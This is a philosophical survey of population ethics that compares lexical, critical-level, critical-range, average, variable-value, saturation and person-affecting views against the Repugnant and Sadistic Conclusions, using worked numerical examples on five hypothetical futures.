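The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion only if we can represent each welfare level by a single number. Ordinary numbers have the *Archimedean property*: any positive number, however small, will exceed any other if we add it to itself often enough. In a comparison of Parfit's that Nebel quotes, a vast row of milk bottles with one drop in each can hold more milk than a few full ones. Welfare may not have this property. Thomas (2018) argues in *Some possibilities in population axiology* that some of the best-known proofs that no population axiology can satisfy all our intuitions also depend on an assumption about the structure of welfare that we need not accept.

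*Lexical total utilitarianism*, as Mogensen calls it, gives each life two numbers. The first measures the things that matter most, which might include friendship, knowledge and autonomy. The second measures lesser goods such as mild pleasures. We add up each number separately across all lives. We then compare populations by their first totals and use the second totals only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match.

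Suppose that one excellent life is worth (100, 0) and a life barely worth living is worth (0, 1), where the first number takes priority. A population of n barely good lives has a total of (0, n), which is worse than (100, 0) however large n is. Welfare still adds up and more of it is still better, but no number of barely good lives is as valuable as the excellent life.

We can apply this to the five futures if we assume that the lives at +10 and −50 get their welfare from the important dimension and the lives at +1 get theirs from the lesser one. Flourishing then totals (1,000, 0), Mixed (950, 0), Crowded (0, 2,000), Empty (0, 0) and Hellish (−500, 0). Crowded drops from first place to third, just above Empty. Hellish and Crowded combined total (−500, 2,000), which is worse than Empty, so the theory also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It also implies that some good lives could outweigh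 any number of mildly bad ones, which some people will find hard to accept.

Whether the theory avoids a similar conclusion about the important goods depends on what those goods are. If friendship or knowledge can come in tiny amounts, a huge population in which each person has only a trace of them, at (0.001, 0), would be better than a smaller one at (100, 0). Nebel suggests that some important goods may be all-or-nothing, such as having enough control over one's life to count as autonomous. Others may be combinations of goods, so that anyone who has them at all has a fairly good life. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and that no pleasure takes priority over any other, cannot use this solution.

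Nebel himself rejects the simple dictionary order as too extreme, because it makes one excellent life better than any number of barely good ones, and the smallest gain in the important column better than any gain in the lesser one. A more moderate view seems more reasonable but is hard to reconcile with separability. On this view, a large number of excellent lives, perhaps ten billion, is better than any number of barely good lives, but a single excellent life is not. Suppose that a million barely good lives are at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, we can then exchange each excellent life for a million barely good ones without making things worse. After ten billion exchanges, we have 10¹⁶ barely good lives that are at least as good as the ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the moderate view.

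He avoids this by giving up the assumption that we can always rank two populations. In his version, a population with a large enough lead in the higher goods is better, whatever lesser goods the two populations contain. A population with a smaller lead is better only if its shortfall in lesser goods stays within a limit. If the shortfall exceeds that limit, neither population is better, and they are not equally good either.

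For example, a lead of more than 50 points in the important column might decide the comparison outright, while each point of a smaller lead outweighs anything less than ten points in the lesser column. One excellent life, scored (10, 0), is then better than 99 barely good lives scored (0, 1) each, but neither better nor worse than 100 or more. Six excellent lives total (60, 0) and are better than any number of barely good lives. Flourishing still ranks easily above Crowded.

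Risk creates another difficulty, which Nebel considers the most serious. Suppose one charity will certainly give sweets to millions of people, and another has a tiny chance of freeing some enslaved children. If the important column always comes first, we must support the second charity, no matter how small its chance of success or how many people would enjoy the sweets. Nebel instead applies his thresholds to the expected amount in each column, so we may support either charity when the chance of freeing the children is small enough. He acknowledges that this may seem too permissive, since it never requires us to choose the sweets.

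Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, presses an objection to both versions. It uses a long row of lives from excellent to barely good, each only slightly worse than the one before. If enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, then either some life in the row is better than any number of lives only slightly worse than it, or a great many populations cannot be ranked against each other. Thornley suggests that one might reasonably prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to either result.

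Nebel replies that it may be vague where lives stop being excellent, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap, and that we should expect any exact boundary to look absurd. The comparison makes the break less surprising, but a great deal of value now depends on a vague boundary. Nebel also says in a note that he had come to seriously doubt whether two things can ever be incomparable in value. If they can't, his version becomes the extreme one he set out to avoid.

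## Critical-level and critical-range views

One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to keep adding up welfare but to charge each life an entry fee. *Critical-level views* subtract a constant c, the critical level, from every individual's welfare before adding. An outcome containing n individuals with welfare levels a₁ to aₙ then has the value

(a₁ − c) + (a₂ − c) + … + (aₙ − c).

A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds the critical level c. The total view is the special case in which c is zero, while c is positive on the views in this section. When two outcomes contain the same number of individuals, subtracting c for each individual lowers both totals equally, so the ranking is the same as on the total view. When the numbers differ, a higher c favours the smaller population. For example, the total view ranks 200 people at welfare 6 above 100 people at welfare 10.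 A critical level of 2 makes the two populations equally good, and any higher level makes the smaller one better.

With c = 2, the five futures come out as follows, again leaving aside the present generation.

| Future | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 × (10 − 2) | 800 |
| Mixed | 100 × (10 − 2) + (−50 − 2) | 748 |
| Empty | none | 0 |
| Hellish | 10 × (−50 − 2) | −520 |
| Crowded | 2,000 × (1 − 2) | −2,000 |

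Crowded, which came first on the total view, is now last. However many people we add to it at +1, it only gets worse.

### Why subtract anything?

The main motive for setting the critical level above zero is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) recommend doing so for this reason in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*. Another motive is that long, unified lives seem better than short, fragmented ones. With c = 2, one life at 10 is worth 8, while two lives half as long, at 5 each, are worth 6 together. Mogensen finds versions of this idea in the philosopher John Broome's work and in a later book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson.

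*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) gives a more formal argument, deriving a general form of the critical-level formula from an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. The axiom is separability applied to people who have already died. The total view also satisfies it, so the argument supports the formula but gives no reason to make c positive.

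A positive c lowers the value of survival relative to improving the lives of whoever survives. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out this century and a 90 per cent chance that 10¹⁶ people will live at an average of 10. With a billion pounds, we could either cut the risk of extinction to 9.9 per cent or raise that average to 10.01. (Thornley writes 9.99 per cent, but his sums use 9.9, and the example works only with that figure.) On the total view, cutting the risk adds 10 × 10¹³ to the expected value of the future and raising the average adds 9 × 10¹³. If c is 4, each extra life at 10 is worth only 6, so cutting the risk adds 6 × 10¹³. Raising the average still adds 9 × 10¹³, so it becomes the better choice.

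### The Sadistic Conclusion

Hellish scores −520 and Crowded −2,000, so on this view it is better for ten people to live in torment than for 2,000 people to live lives that they are, on balance, glad to have. Even 521 lives at +1 would score worse than Hellish. This ranking is an instance of the *Sadistic Conclusion*, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius identified: for any population of awful lives, some population of lives worth living is worse.

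How bad this seems depends on where c lies. As Bykvist (2007) explains, if the critical level is that of a fairly good life, the view implies that a population of miserable people can be better than a much larger one of people with good lives, which deserves the name "sadistic". A lower level makes this implication less objectionable but the Repugnant Conclusion more troublesome, because enough lives only slightly above c can still outweigh any number of excellent ones. Broome answers that the level is vague, so there is no precise point at which lives start to count in favour of an outcome.

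Thornley combines the two problems in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Two lives could be identical except that one contains slightly more pain, about as much as two hangnails cause. If c = 2, their welfare levels might be 2.01 and 1.99. Then 80,001 lives of the better kind are better than Flourishing, and 52,001 of the worse kind are worse than Hellish. A single life at 2.01 is also better than any number of lives at 1.99. These lives could be long and full of joys and sorrows, so we would expect a hangnail to make almost no difference to them.

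The total view has the same kind of break at zero, as Thornley's argument implies, but zero is the point where a life stops being good for the person living it. A break at 2 is harder to defend because lives just above and just below it are all worth living.

### A range instead of a level

Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) describes this as an instinct that the added person's wellbeing is "ethically neutral", apart from its effects on others. He also observes that we think this is true of more than one level of wellbeing (quoted in Rabinowicz, *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*).

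A single critical level cannot capture the idea that adding a person is neutral across a range of welfare levels. Suppose that adding Ann at welfare level 3 and adding her at level 4 are each exactly as good as not adding her. Then adding her at 3 is exactly as good as adding her at 4, which cannot be right, because level 4 is better for Ann and worse for nobody.

*Critical-range views* avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that we can always rank two outcomes, which Nebel also drops. On these views, we calculate the value of each outcome at every critical level in some range. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B only if its value is at least as high at every level in the range. If neither outcome passes this test, they are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

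In Thornley's example, one population has a single life at welfare level 5 and another has three lives at level 2. If the critical level is 0, their values are 5 and 6. If it is 4, their values are 1 and −6. On a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 4, the two populations are incommensurable, because their ranking changes within the range.

Philosophers interpret the gap in different ways. Rabinowicz thinks such outcomes are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome thinks it is indeterminate which is better, so Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, describes Broome's view as having one vague positive level.

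The exact rule matters at the ends of the range. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, point out that earlier writers often treated two rules as equivalent. The rule above requires A to score at least as high as B at every critical level, while the other counts A as better only if it scores strictly higher at every level. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 2, inclusive, and we add a life at exactly 2. The outcome's value rises at every critical level below 2 and stays the same at 2, so adding the life is an improvement under the first rule but not the second.

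A critical range from 0 to 2 leaves most of the order of the five futures intact. Flourishing is better than Mixed, which is better than Empty, which is better than Hellish. Crowded comes first if the critical level c is below about 0.5 and last if it is above about 1.3, so it is incommensurable with all the others. We therefore don't have to say that Crowded is worse than Hellish, but we can't say that it is better either.

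### Greedy neutrality

Broome noticed that adding a person in the range can affect our other judgements, even though the addition is supposed to be neutral. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4 and one person lives at 20. We lower this person's welfare to 19 and add someone at 2. One change is bad and the other supposedly neutral, so the result should be worse. But the original outcome scores 20 with c = 0 and 16 with c = 4, while the new one scores 21 and 13, so the two are incommensurable. However many times we repeat these two changes, the result will never be worse than the original outcome.

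Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can stop losses from counting when they should. Harvard's summary of one of his talks, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, extends the worry to environmental policy. Such policies usually change how many people will live, so we might be unable to say that a policy makes things worse even if it is very harmful. Some philosophers, including Rabinowicz, accept greedy neutrality as a tolerable drawback.

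Thornley raises further objections to critical-range views. A *blank* life contains nothing good or bad, like a minute of dreamless sleep. If blank lives fall within the range, adding enough of them to a population of wonderful lives makes it no better than a population of awful ones. Moving the range does not help, because it will then include some lives containing only happiness or only suffering, and adding these will have the same effect. Depending on where the range ends, a single life with two seconds of happiness might also be no worse than any number of lives with one second each.

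### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley's own proposal places the imprecision within each life. Suppose a child must eat five Brussels sprouts to get dessert. Doing so may be neither worth it nor not worth it. That may still be true if a parent takes away one sprout, in which case the two original options were not equally good. Critical-range views cannot allow for this, because they assign each life a single number and can therefore always rank two lives, or two populations of the same size.

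On his *Imprecise Exchange Rates View*, a life has separate scores for happiness and suffering. We multiply happiness by a weight and suffering by one minus that weight, then subtract the second result from the first to get the life's total. We do this for every weight in a range, say from 0.4 to 0.6. One life is better than another if its total is at least as high on every weight in the range and higher on some.

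Suppose one life contains 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another contains 10 and 6. If happiness has a weight of 0.4 and suffering 0.6, the lives score 1 and 0.4. If the weights are swapped, they score 2 and 3.6. Neither life is better, because the two weightings rank them differently. Under this range of weights, a life is good when it contains more than one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, bad when it contains less than two thirds as much, and neither good nor bad in between.

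We add up people's scores without subtracting anything for each life. Any life that is good for the person living it therefore improves the outcome, which avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Blank lives score zero on every weight, so adding them doesn't change how outcomes compare.

The view also distinguishes two kinds of life that might both be put at +1. A life of mild pleasure and no pain is good on every weight, while a life with 11 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is neither good nor bad. If everyone in Crowded had the second kind of life, adding more of them would not make Crowded better than Flourishing. But the Repugnant Conclusion still holds for lives of mild, unmixed pleasure, since enough of them will exceed any total. Thornley's view therefore avoids only the versions he finds most disturbing.

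### Where does one life end?

Critical-level and critical-range views subtract c once for each life, so the value they assign depends on which experiences belong to the same life. On the total view, if one stretch of experience is worth 5 and another is worth 4, together they are worth 9, whether one person or two people had them. Thornley argues that depending on how experiences are divided into lives is a serious problem for any view that subtracts a constant.

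He imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a possible person called Leah. At setting 0 it changes nothing, and at setting 1,000 it replaces Emile completely. Emile lives a stretch of life worth 5 and enters the machine, and whoever walks out lives a stretch worth 4. With a critical level of 4, the outcome is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if the two stretches belong to one life, but (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if they belong to two. If Emile had stayed out of the machine and lived a life worth 6, the outcome would have been worth 6 − 4 = 2.

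So if Emile's life ends at an exact setting, a few more cells and faint memories change the outcome from clearly better than Emile's life at 6 to worse. On a critical range from 0 to 4, the outcome goes from better to incommensurable.

A supporter could reply that the boundary between one life and another is gradual, so we should subtract more the less the person who walks out resembles Emile. Thornley responds with the case of a scientist who can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun, with a life worth 9, or someone entirely new, with a life worth 10. If the duplicate resembles the pharaoh closely enough, we subtract less than 3 for him, and creating him is better even though the new person would be happier. The scientist might therefore need to research details of Tutankhamun's life, such as whether he liked honey, to choose well. Supporters of critical-level views often cite it as an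 advantage that their theory makes such research into ancient Egypt unnecessary.

Alternatively, we could say that a life that stops cannot resume, just as lighting a new fire where one went out does not bring back the old one, however similar they are. The duplicate would then certainly be a new person. But if someone with a wonderful life kept blinking out of existence for an instant, each blink would end one life and start another, and we would have to subtract the critical level again each time. Enough people like this would make an outcome worse than any given population of awful lives.

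Splitting raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a surgeon divides Asiya's brain and puts each half into a copy of her body, and both people continue her stream of consciousness. If we subtract c when people divide, a large enough group of happy people who keep dividing can be worse than a group in torment. If we don't subtract it, replacing excellent lives with vast numbers of branches that are each barely worth living can count as an improvement, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

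These cases are far from ordinary experience, and someone who distrusts intuitions about them will find the argument less convincing. Thornley replies that none of them breaks a known law of nature. Similar events might be routine for digital minds, which could perhaps be paused and copied.

### Short-lived copies

The economist Robin Hanson has described a possible economy run by *ems*, minds made by scanning human brains and running them on computers. Ems would be easy to copy, and Hanson expects them to do most of their work as *spurs*, copies that exist for a few minutes or hours to complete one task.

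Mogensen points out that a spur exists so briefly that its lifetime welfare would almost certainly fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical-level view would then count Hanson's future as a moral catastrophe, even if every spur enjoyed its work.

The result depends on whether each spur has a life of its own. Suppose a spur enjoys an hour worth 0.001, and c = 2. A billion spurs add a million to the value of the outcome if their experiences belong to the lives of the ems they came from, but subtract almost two billion if each spur is a separate life. Someone who thinks lives are like fires would probably subtract c for each spur, since it begins as a separate process, but someone who subtracts nothing when a person splits could treat spurs as branches and welcome them. So how good this future is depends on a question about identity that has no obvious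 answer, even though the spurs' experiences are the same either way.

### Wild animals

Many animals have short lives, and some may be capable of only a narrow range of welfare. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) suggests that a narrow range is especially plausible for invertebrates, and that many small mammals, fish, reptiles and birds may also have much narrower ranges than ours. These animals may feel less intense pleasure and pain and lack access to goods such as scientific understanding.

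If so, most wild animals probably fall below a critical level suited to humans, even if their lives are worth living. Mogensen infers that the world would then be better without almost all of them. Humanity's destruction of wildlife would hardly count against our survival, and our ability to protect the biosphere as the Sun brightens would not count in its favour. The total view implies the reverse if wild animals have good lives.

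We could avoid this result by setting a lower critical level for other species. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson support this in their later book, because they think a positive level reflects the value of an integrated life. An animal that lives only in the present has no such life, so they would set its critical level at zero.

But then the Repugnant Conclusion comes back with animals in place of people. If ants have a critical level of zero and humans have one of 2, a contented ant at +1 adds 1 to the value of the outcome. Flourishing, with its hundred excellent human lives, is worth 800, so 801 such ants would be better. *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* quotes a passage in which Parfit finds much the same conclusion repugnant when the animals are cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun.

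Levels that vary by species also lead to an odd comparison between individuals. *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* asks whether a human's existence is better than an animal's when both have the same welfare. With the levels just given, it is worse, because a new human at +1 makes the world worse by 1 and a new ant at +1 makes it better by 1. The two main motives for a positive critical level therefore conflict. A level meant to protect the unity of a life should not apply to ants, but one meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has to.

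## Average, variable-value and saturation views

On the total view and on critical-level views, a life adds the same value to an outcome no matter who else exists. Some philosophers reject this and think the value of adding a life may depend on how well others live on average, how many others there are, or how closely its experiences resemble theirs.

### The average view

The simplest theory of this kind ranks outcomes by average welfare. If n individuals have welfare levels a₁ to aₙ, the outcome has the value

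(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

The average view covers everyone who ever lives, so the last column of the table adds a present generation of 100 people at +5. Without them, Empty would contain nobody, so it would have no average and could not be ranked.

| Future | Later lives alone | With 100 present lives at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 7.5 |
| Mixed | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Empty | no average | 5 |
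| Crowded | 1 | 1.2 |
| Hellish | −50 | 0 |

Flourishing ranks above Crowded in both columns, and would still do so if Crowded had a trillion people. In the last column, Crowded is also worse than Empty, because its 2,000 people, though glad to be alive, lower the average from 5 to 1.2.

Few philosophers endorse the average view, as Tarsney and Thomas note, and its treatment of suffering is hard to accept. Taken alone, Hellish has an average of −50 whether it contains ten lives or ten billion, and adding a billion people at −49 would improve it. The view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If a hundred people live at +10, adding one person at −50 lowers the average to 9.41, while adding eight people at +1 lowers it to 9.33, so on this view it is better to add the tormented life.

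On the average view, whether it is good to have a child now depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their welfare counts towards the average. The philosopher Kalle Grill tries to avoid this "Egyptology objection" by averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the value of a new life can still depend on other lives that seem irrelevant, and that Grill's view has another, decisive drawback.

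The drawback appears when people move between generations. Suppose Anna at 10 and Ben at 6 belong to one generation, and Cara at 2 belongs to the next. The averages are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Now suppose Ben's parents freeze the embryo, so that he is born a generation later, and all three people are each one point worse off. The averages are now 9 and 3, which add up to 12, so the outcome counts as better even though everyone is worse off.

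### Variable-value views

Thomas Hurka introduced a compromise between total and average welfare in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version of it in 1989. On these *variable-value views*, extra people matter less the more people there are. The value of an outcome is

average welfare × g(n),

where g(n) grows with the number of people n, but more and more slowly, and never passes some ceiling. While the population is small, g(n) can be close to n, and the formula gives roughly the total. Once the population is very large, g(n) barely changes, and only the average matters.

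For example, let g(n) be 100n / (n + 100), which has a ceiling of 100. Taken alone, Flourishing is then worth 500, Mixed about 473, Crowded about 95 and Hellish about −455, and we can set Empty at zero. Twelve lives at +10 are worth more than 100, and no number of lives at +1 is. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

The ceiling also limits how bad suffering can be. With this g, adding one life at −50 to an empty world lowers the world's value by about 50, but going from one million such lives to two million lowers it by only about 0.25.

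### What a large background does

Both views seem to weaken the argument from astronomical scale, because under both, value does not grow in proportion to the number of lives. Tarsney and Thomas show that this changes once we count a large enough *background population*, meaning everyone whose existence and welfare our choice does not affect.

Suppose N background lives have an average welfare of c, and we add k lives with an average of x. The overall average rises by

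k(x − c) / (N + k).

The numerator, k(x − c), is the value of the new lives on a critical-level view whose critical level is c. If N is far larger than the number of lives we could add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so ranking the options by overall average gives the same order as that critical-level view. Variable-value views behave the same way, because a huge background population brings g so close to its ceiling that adding people hardly changes it.

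So the background average determines which lives are worth adding. Suppose there are 1,000 background lives averaging −5. If we add ten lives at −3, total welfare is −5,030 for 1,010 people, and the average rises to about −4.98. The addition therefore counts as an improvement, even though the ten people would have been better off never existing. Adding 10,000 lives at −3 would even be better than adding Flourishing, because it would raise the average to −3.18 rather than −3.64. Tarsney and Thomas prove that whenever the background average is negative, then for any population of good lives, some larger population of bad lives would be a better addition to a large enough background.

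A background population with an average welfare of exactly zero leads to a variant of the Repugnant Conclusion called *Repugnant Addition*. There is also a formula for how large the background must be before the average view agrees with its critical-level counterpart. For Crowded and Flourishing, the threshold is 1,800 lives, beyond which the average view ranks Crowded as the better addition. Variable-value views have no such general threshold, because g can stay close to n up to any population size.

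### Past animals and distant civilisations

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, but animals make the background population much larger. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. That comes to 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Similar assumptions about vertebrates over 500 million years give 5 × 10²⁰.

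If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, a mouse counts for less than a human. Even if we treat all mammals as mice, they still amount to about 2.3 × 10¹³ human lives under this weighting.

Most of these animals lived briefly, so their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero, and Tarsney and Thomas think it likely to be slightly negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. The average view would then behave almost like the total view, except that adding lives just below zero could count as an improvement. But if the universe contains advanced civilisations, their members might vastly outnumber animals, and nobody knows how well they live. Their average welfare might be so high that adding excellent human lives would make the world worse, or so low that adding miserable ones would make it better.

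The background also affects the case for preventing extinction. Suppose ten billion people live at welfare level 1 today, and 10¹⁷ people will live at level 2 if we avoid a catastrophe. With no background, the average view makes avoiding the catastrophe about twice as good as raising everyone alive to 1.5. With 10¹³ background lives averaging zero, avoiding it is about 4,000 times as good, and with 10²⁰, about 40 million times as good. These figures assume the outcomes are certain, and Tarsney and Thomas leave open how a supporter of the average view should treat risks. If future people would have lives worse than the background average, the same reasoning would count in favour of extinction.

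A supporter of the average view could try to ignore everyone our choices cannot affect, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better, and that people at different times could work against each other even if they shared the same theory. In their example, one agent knows that a second will later create either three people at welfare level 5 or one person at 6. If the first agent creates someone at 0 who dies before the second acts, the second will ignore that life and create the one person at 6. If the first creates someone at −1 who is still alive, the second will create the three people at 5, because this gives a higher average once the life at −1 is included. For the first agent, these outcomes average 3 and 3.5, so it is better to create the person at −1. Yet both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed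 by the three at 5 to this result.

### Why variety might matter

William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a theory in which experiences affect one another's value only if they are similar. The research organisation Forethought released MacAskill's first draft, *The Saturation View*, in April 2026. The draft begins with two worlds of the same size. In one, everyone has a very good life and no two lives are much alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first.

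MacAskill thinks a world of varied lives is better than an equally large world of copies of its best-off member. But the world of copies is better on any theory that ranks outcomes only by welfare levels and on which making people better off improves an outcome. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would be an improvement, and the result would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies. If a future civilisation can copy digital minds, such theories imply that it should fill the universe with copies of whichever mind yields the most welfare for the resources it uses.

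His main argument for valuing variety is that most of us would not choose to relive our best possible moment forever, even if we could never get bored. He thinks the same preference for variety within a life should apply across different lives. Paolo Lammens, who commented on MacAskill's forum post about *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that anyone can really imagine never being bored. He thinks the intuition would disappear if we held welfare fixed.

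Thornley objects that replacing the copies with varied people makes some individuals worse off and benefits nobody. In his reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what people get from them. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some moments worse than the best available, and that there is no legitimate complaint on behalf of those moments. This comparison is persuasive only if the boundaries between people matter as little as the boundaries between moments, because one person lives through the whole of a varied life but nobody lives through the whole of a varied universe.

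### How experiences saturate

The theory uses a space of *types* of experience. Types lie close together when the experiences are alike, for example in emotional tone, complexity or content. Welfare is not part of a type. Each experience adds *intensity* to its own type and to those nearby, in proportion to its welfare, and good and bad experiences build up separate intensities. A function φ converts each intensity into a number between 0 and 1, and it rises more slowly as the intensity grows. The value of a world is then the sum, over all types s, of

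C(s) × [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))],

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at s, and C(s) is the most that s can contribute. (If the space is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under many small lights. Each good experience sends current to the lights above its own colour, and each light gets less additional brightness from the same current as it approaches its maximum.

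The draft illustrates the idea with φ(x) = x / (x + 1). If we ignore the effect on nearby types and set every C(s) to 1, a single experience at +1 is worth 0.5. Three such experiences are worth 0.75 together if they are of the same type and 1.5 if they are of different types.

The five futures specify only welfare, so we also need to state how similar the lives are. The next table treats each life as a single unit.

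| Future | All lives of one type | Every life of a different type |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 0.9990 | 90.9 |
| Mixed | 0.0186 | 89.9 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded | 0.9995 | 1,000 |
| Hellish | −0.9980 | −9.8 |

The flourishing lives are worth about ninety times as much when they are all different as when they are all alike, and in the latter case one terrible life nearly cancels out their value. These figures exaggerate the effect because this φ levels off almost immediately. MacAskill prefers a φ that stays nearly straight until there are a great many similar experiences, so that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first.

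### The Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism

The table also shows that valuing variety is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since 2,000 different barely good lives easily beat Flourishing. MacAskill therefore assumes *low-welfare confinement*, meaning that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the space, however many there are. In the Forethought draft's toy model, barely good experiences affect only one of nine types, so a world of them is worth less than 1, while a world of excellent experiences can approach 9. The second step of Huemer's argument, from A+ to Z, then fails because bringing everyone down to a low level destroys most of the variety.

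Lammens calls this assumption an ad hoc patch. For all we know, barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. The second is that we should measure variety by which differences are worth having, and our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that the differences among barely good lives are not worth having. But this builds the desired answer into the measure of variety, so it can't explain why that answer is right. The first defence avoids this problem, but it applies to experiences, not whole lives. A life barely worth living could contain both rapture and agony, and a vast population of such lives could include every type of joy. MacAskill accepts that the Repugnant Conclusion returns for these lives, but does not find it repugnant in this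 case.

He could avoid this by treating whole lives as the units. But then it could be better to help someone with an unusual life than to give more help to someone worse off whose life resembles many others.

Limiting total value also avoids fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good is better than a large good that is certain. If no world can be worth more than 9, a certain outcome worth 4.5 is better than any gamble that offers a less than even chance of something wonderful and nothing otherwise.

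Unlike the average view, the saturation view makes the ancient Egyptians relevant to our choices only if their experiences closely resemble those we might create. But an infinite universe might already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. On the simplest version of the view, nothing we did could then change the world's value. MacAskill concedes that this may be our situation, and he leans towards using infinitely small numbers so that each new experience still affects that value.

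### When suffering saturates

MacAskill considers a view on which suffering adds up without limit while the value of happiness saturates. There would then be a limit to how good a world could be, but not to how bad. Anyone who maximised expected value would be fanatical about preventing tiny chances of vast suffering. For any amount of extreme suffering, there would also be a worse world made up of blissful lives and enough lives with wellbeing just below zero.

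His default is to treat suffering and happiness symmetrically, although he thinks the worst possible world may well be further from zero in value than the best. If it is, a large and varied enough population of sufferers would be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. He is unsure whether this is a problem.

If suffering saturates by type, a thousand different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated a thousand times. MacAskill weakly shares this intuition, but the commenter JKM does not. Given a choice between alternating the worst possible torture with a slightly milder one and enduring only the milder one, JKM would choose the latter, simply because it involves less suffering.

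A more serious difficulty is what MacAskill calls *cheap suffering*. Suppose 200 beings already endure the same kind of torment at −50 each. With the φ used above, their suffering counts as −0.99990. Creating another 200 like them lowers the total to −0.99995, so the new victims make the world worse by only 0.00005. One faint pleasure of a new type, at +0.001, would add about twenty times that amount, so creating it together with the 200 victims would improve the world.

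Tobias Häberli, another commenter, objects that torture is no less bad for its victim just because similar torture has already happened. Under MacAskill's theory, how bad it is would also depend on what distant aliens have experienced, which we may never know. MacAskill regards cases like this as the strongest argument against his theory.

MacAskill replies that similar results follow from any theory that limits how bad a world can be, if we also maximise expected value. Suppose we think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. We can do nothing, or choose a plan that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If the full universe already contains enough suffering, any such theory implies that we should choose the plan. MacAskill concludes that we must accept that extra suffering can count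 for very little, accept fanaticism or stop maximising expected value. His argument shows that rival theories have a comparable problem, but it does not make the result easier to accept.

MacAskill also suggests that if the limit is astronomically low and the curve stays nearly straight for long enough, extra suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, and our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. But some s-risks would involve such numbers, since a civilisation might run the same suffering program a vast number of times. On the symmetric version, the harm from a single type of torment can never exceed a fixed amount, and happiness spread over enough other types would outweigh it. With the φ used above, two joyful experiences of different types at +10 are together worth 1.8, which outweighs a trillion identical lives of agony.

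In his reply to comments, MacAskill mentions a variant with many types of good experience and only one type of bad experience. Repeated torture would then be as bad as an equal amount of varied torture, and the total could fall to the lower limit. But all kinds of suffering would count towards the same limit, so after enough suffering of any kind, further suffering of every kind would barely lower the total.

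## Person-affecting views and the procreation asymmetry

On most of the theories described so far, we judge a new life by what it adds to the world as a whole. On *person-affecting views*, we instead ask how an act affects particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Thornley quotes this slogan in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* before arguing against it.

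Narveson first discussed the *procreation asymmetry* in 1967, and Jeff McMahan gave it that name in 1981. It is the view that adding a bad life makes an outcome worse but adding a good life does not make it better. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, calls this the evaluative version and also defends a normative version, on which we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. One can accept the normative version without ranking outcomes.

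### Who could complain?

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, supports the asymmetry with two examples. One button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. If we don't create Eve, nobody exists to complain, but if we create Zeke, he has a very good complaint. So we can treat the two cases differently without claiming that suffering matters more than happiness.

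Eve would be grateful if we created her, so one could ask why her gratitude doesn't count when Zeke's complaint does. Pummer replies that an act is wrong because of what someone could say against it, and that many people find this account compelling.

Frick explains the asymmetry differently. Many philosophers think of wellbeing as something to promote, which implies that there is no deep difference between making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person. Frick thinks that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence, and he compares them to our reasons to keep promises. If you make a promise you should keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. On this comparison, creating Zeke is like making a promise that you know you will break.

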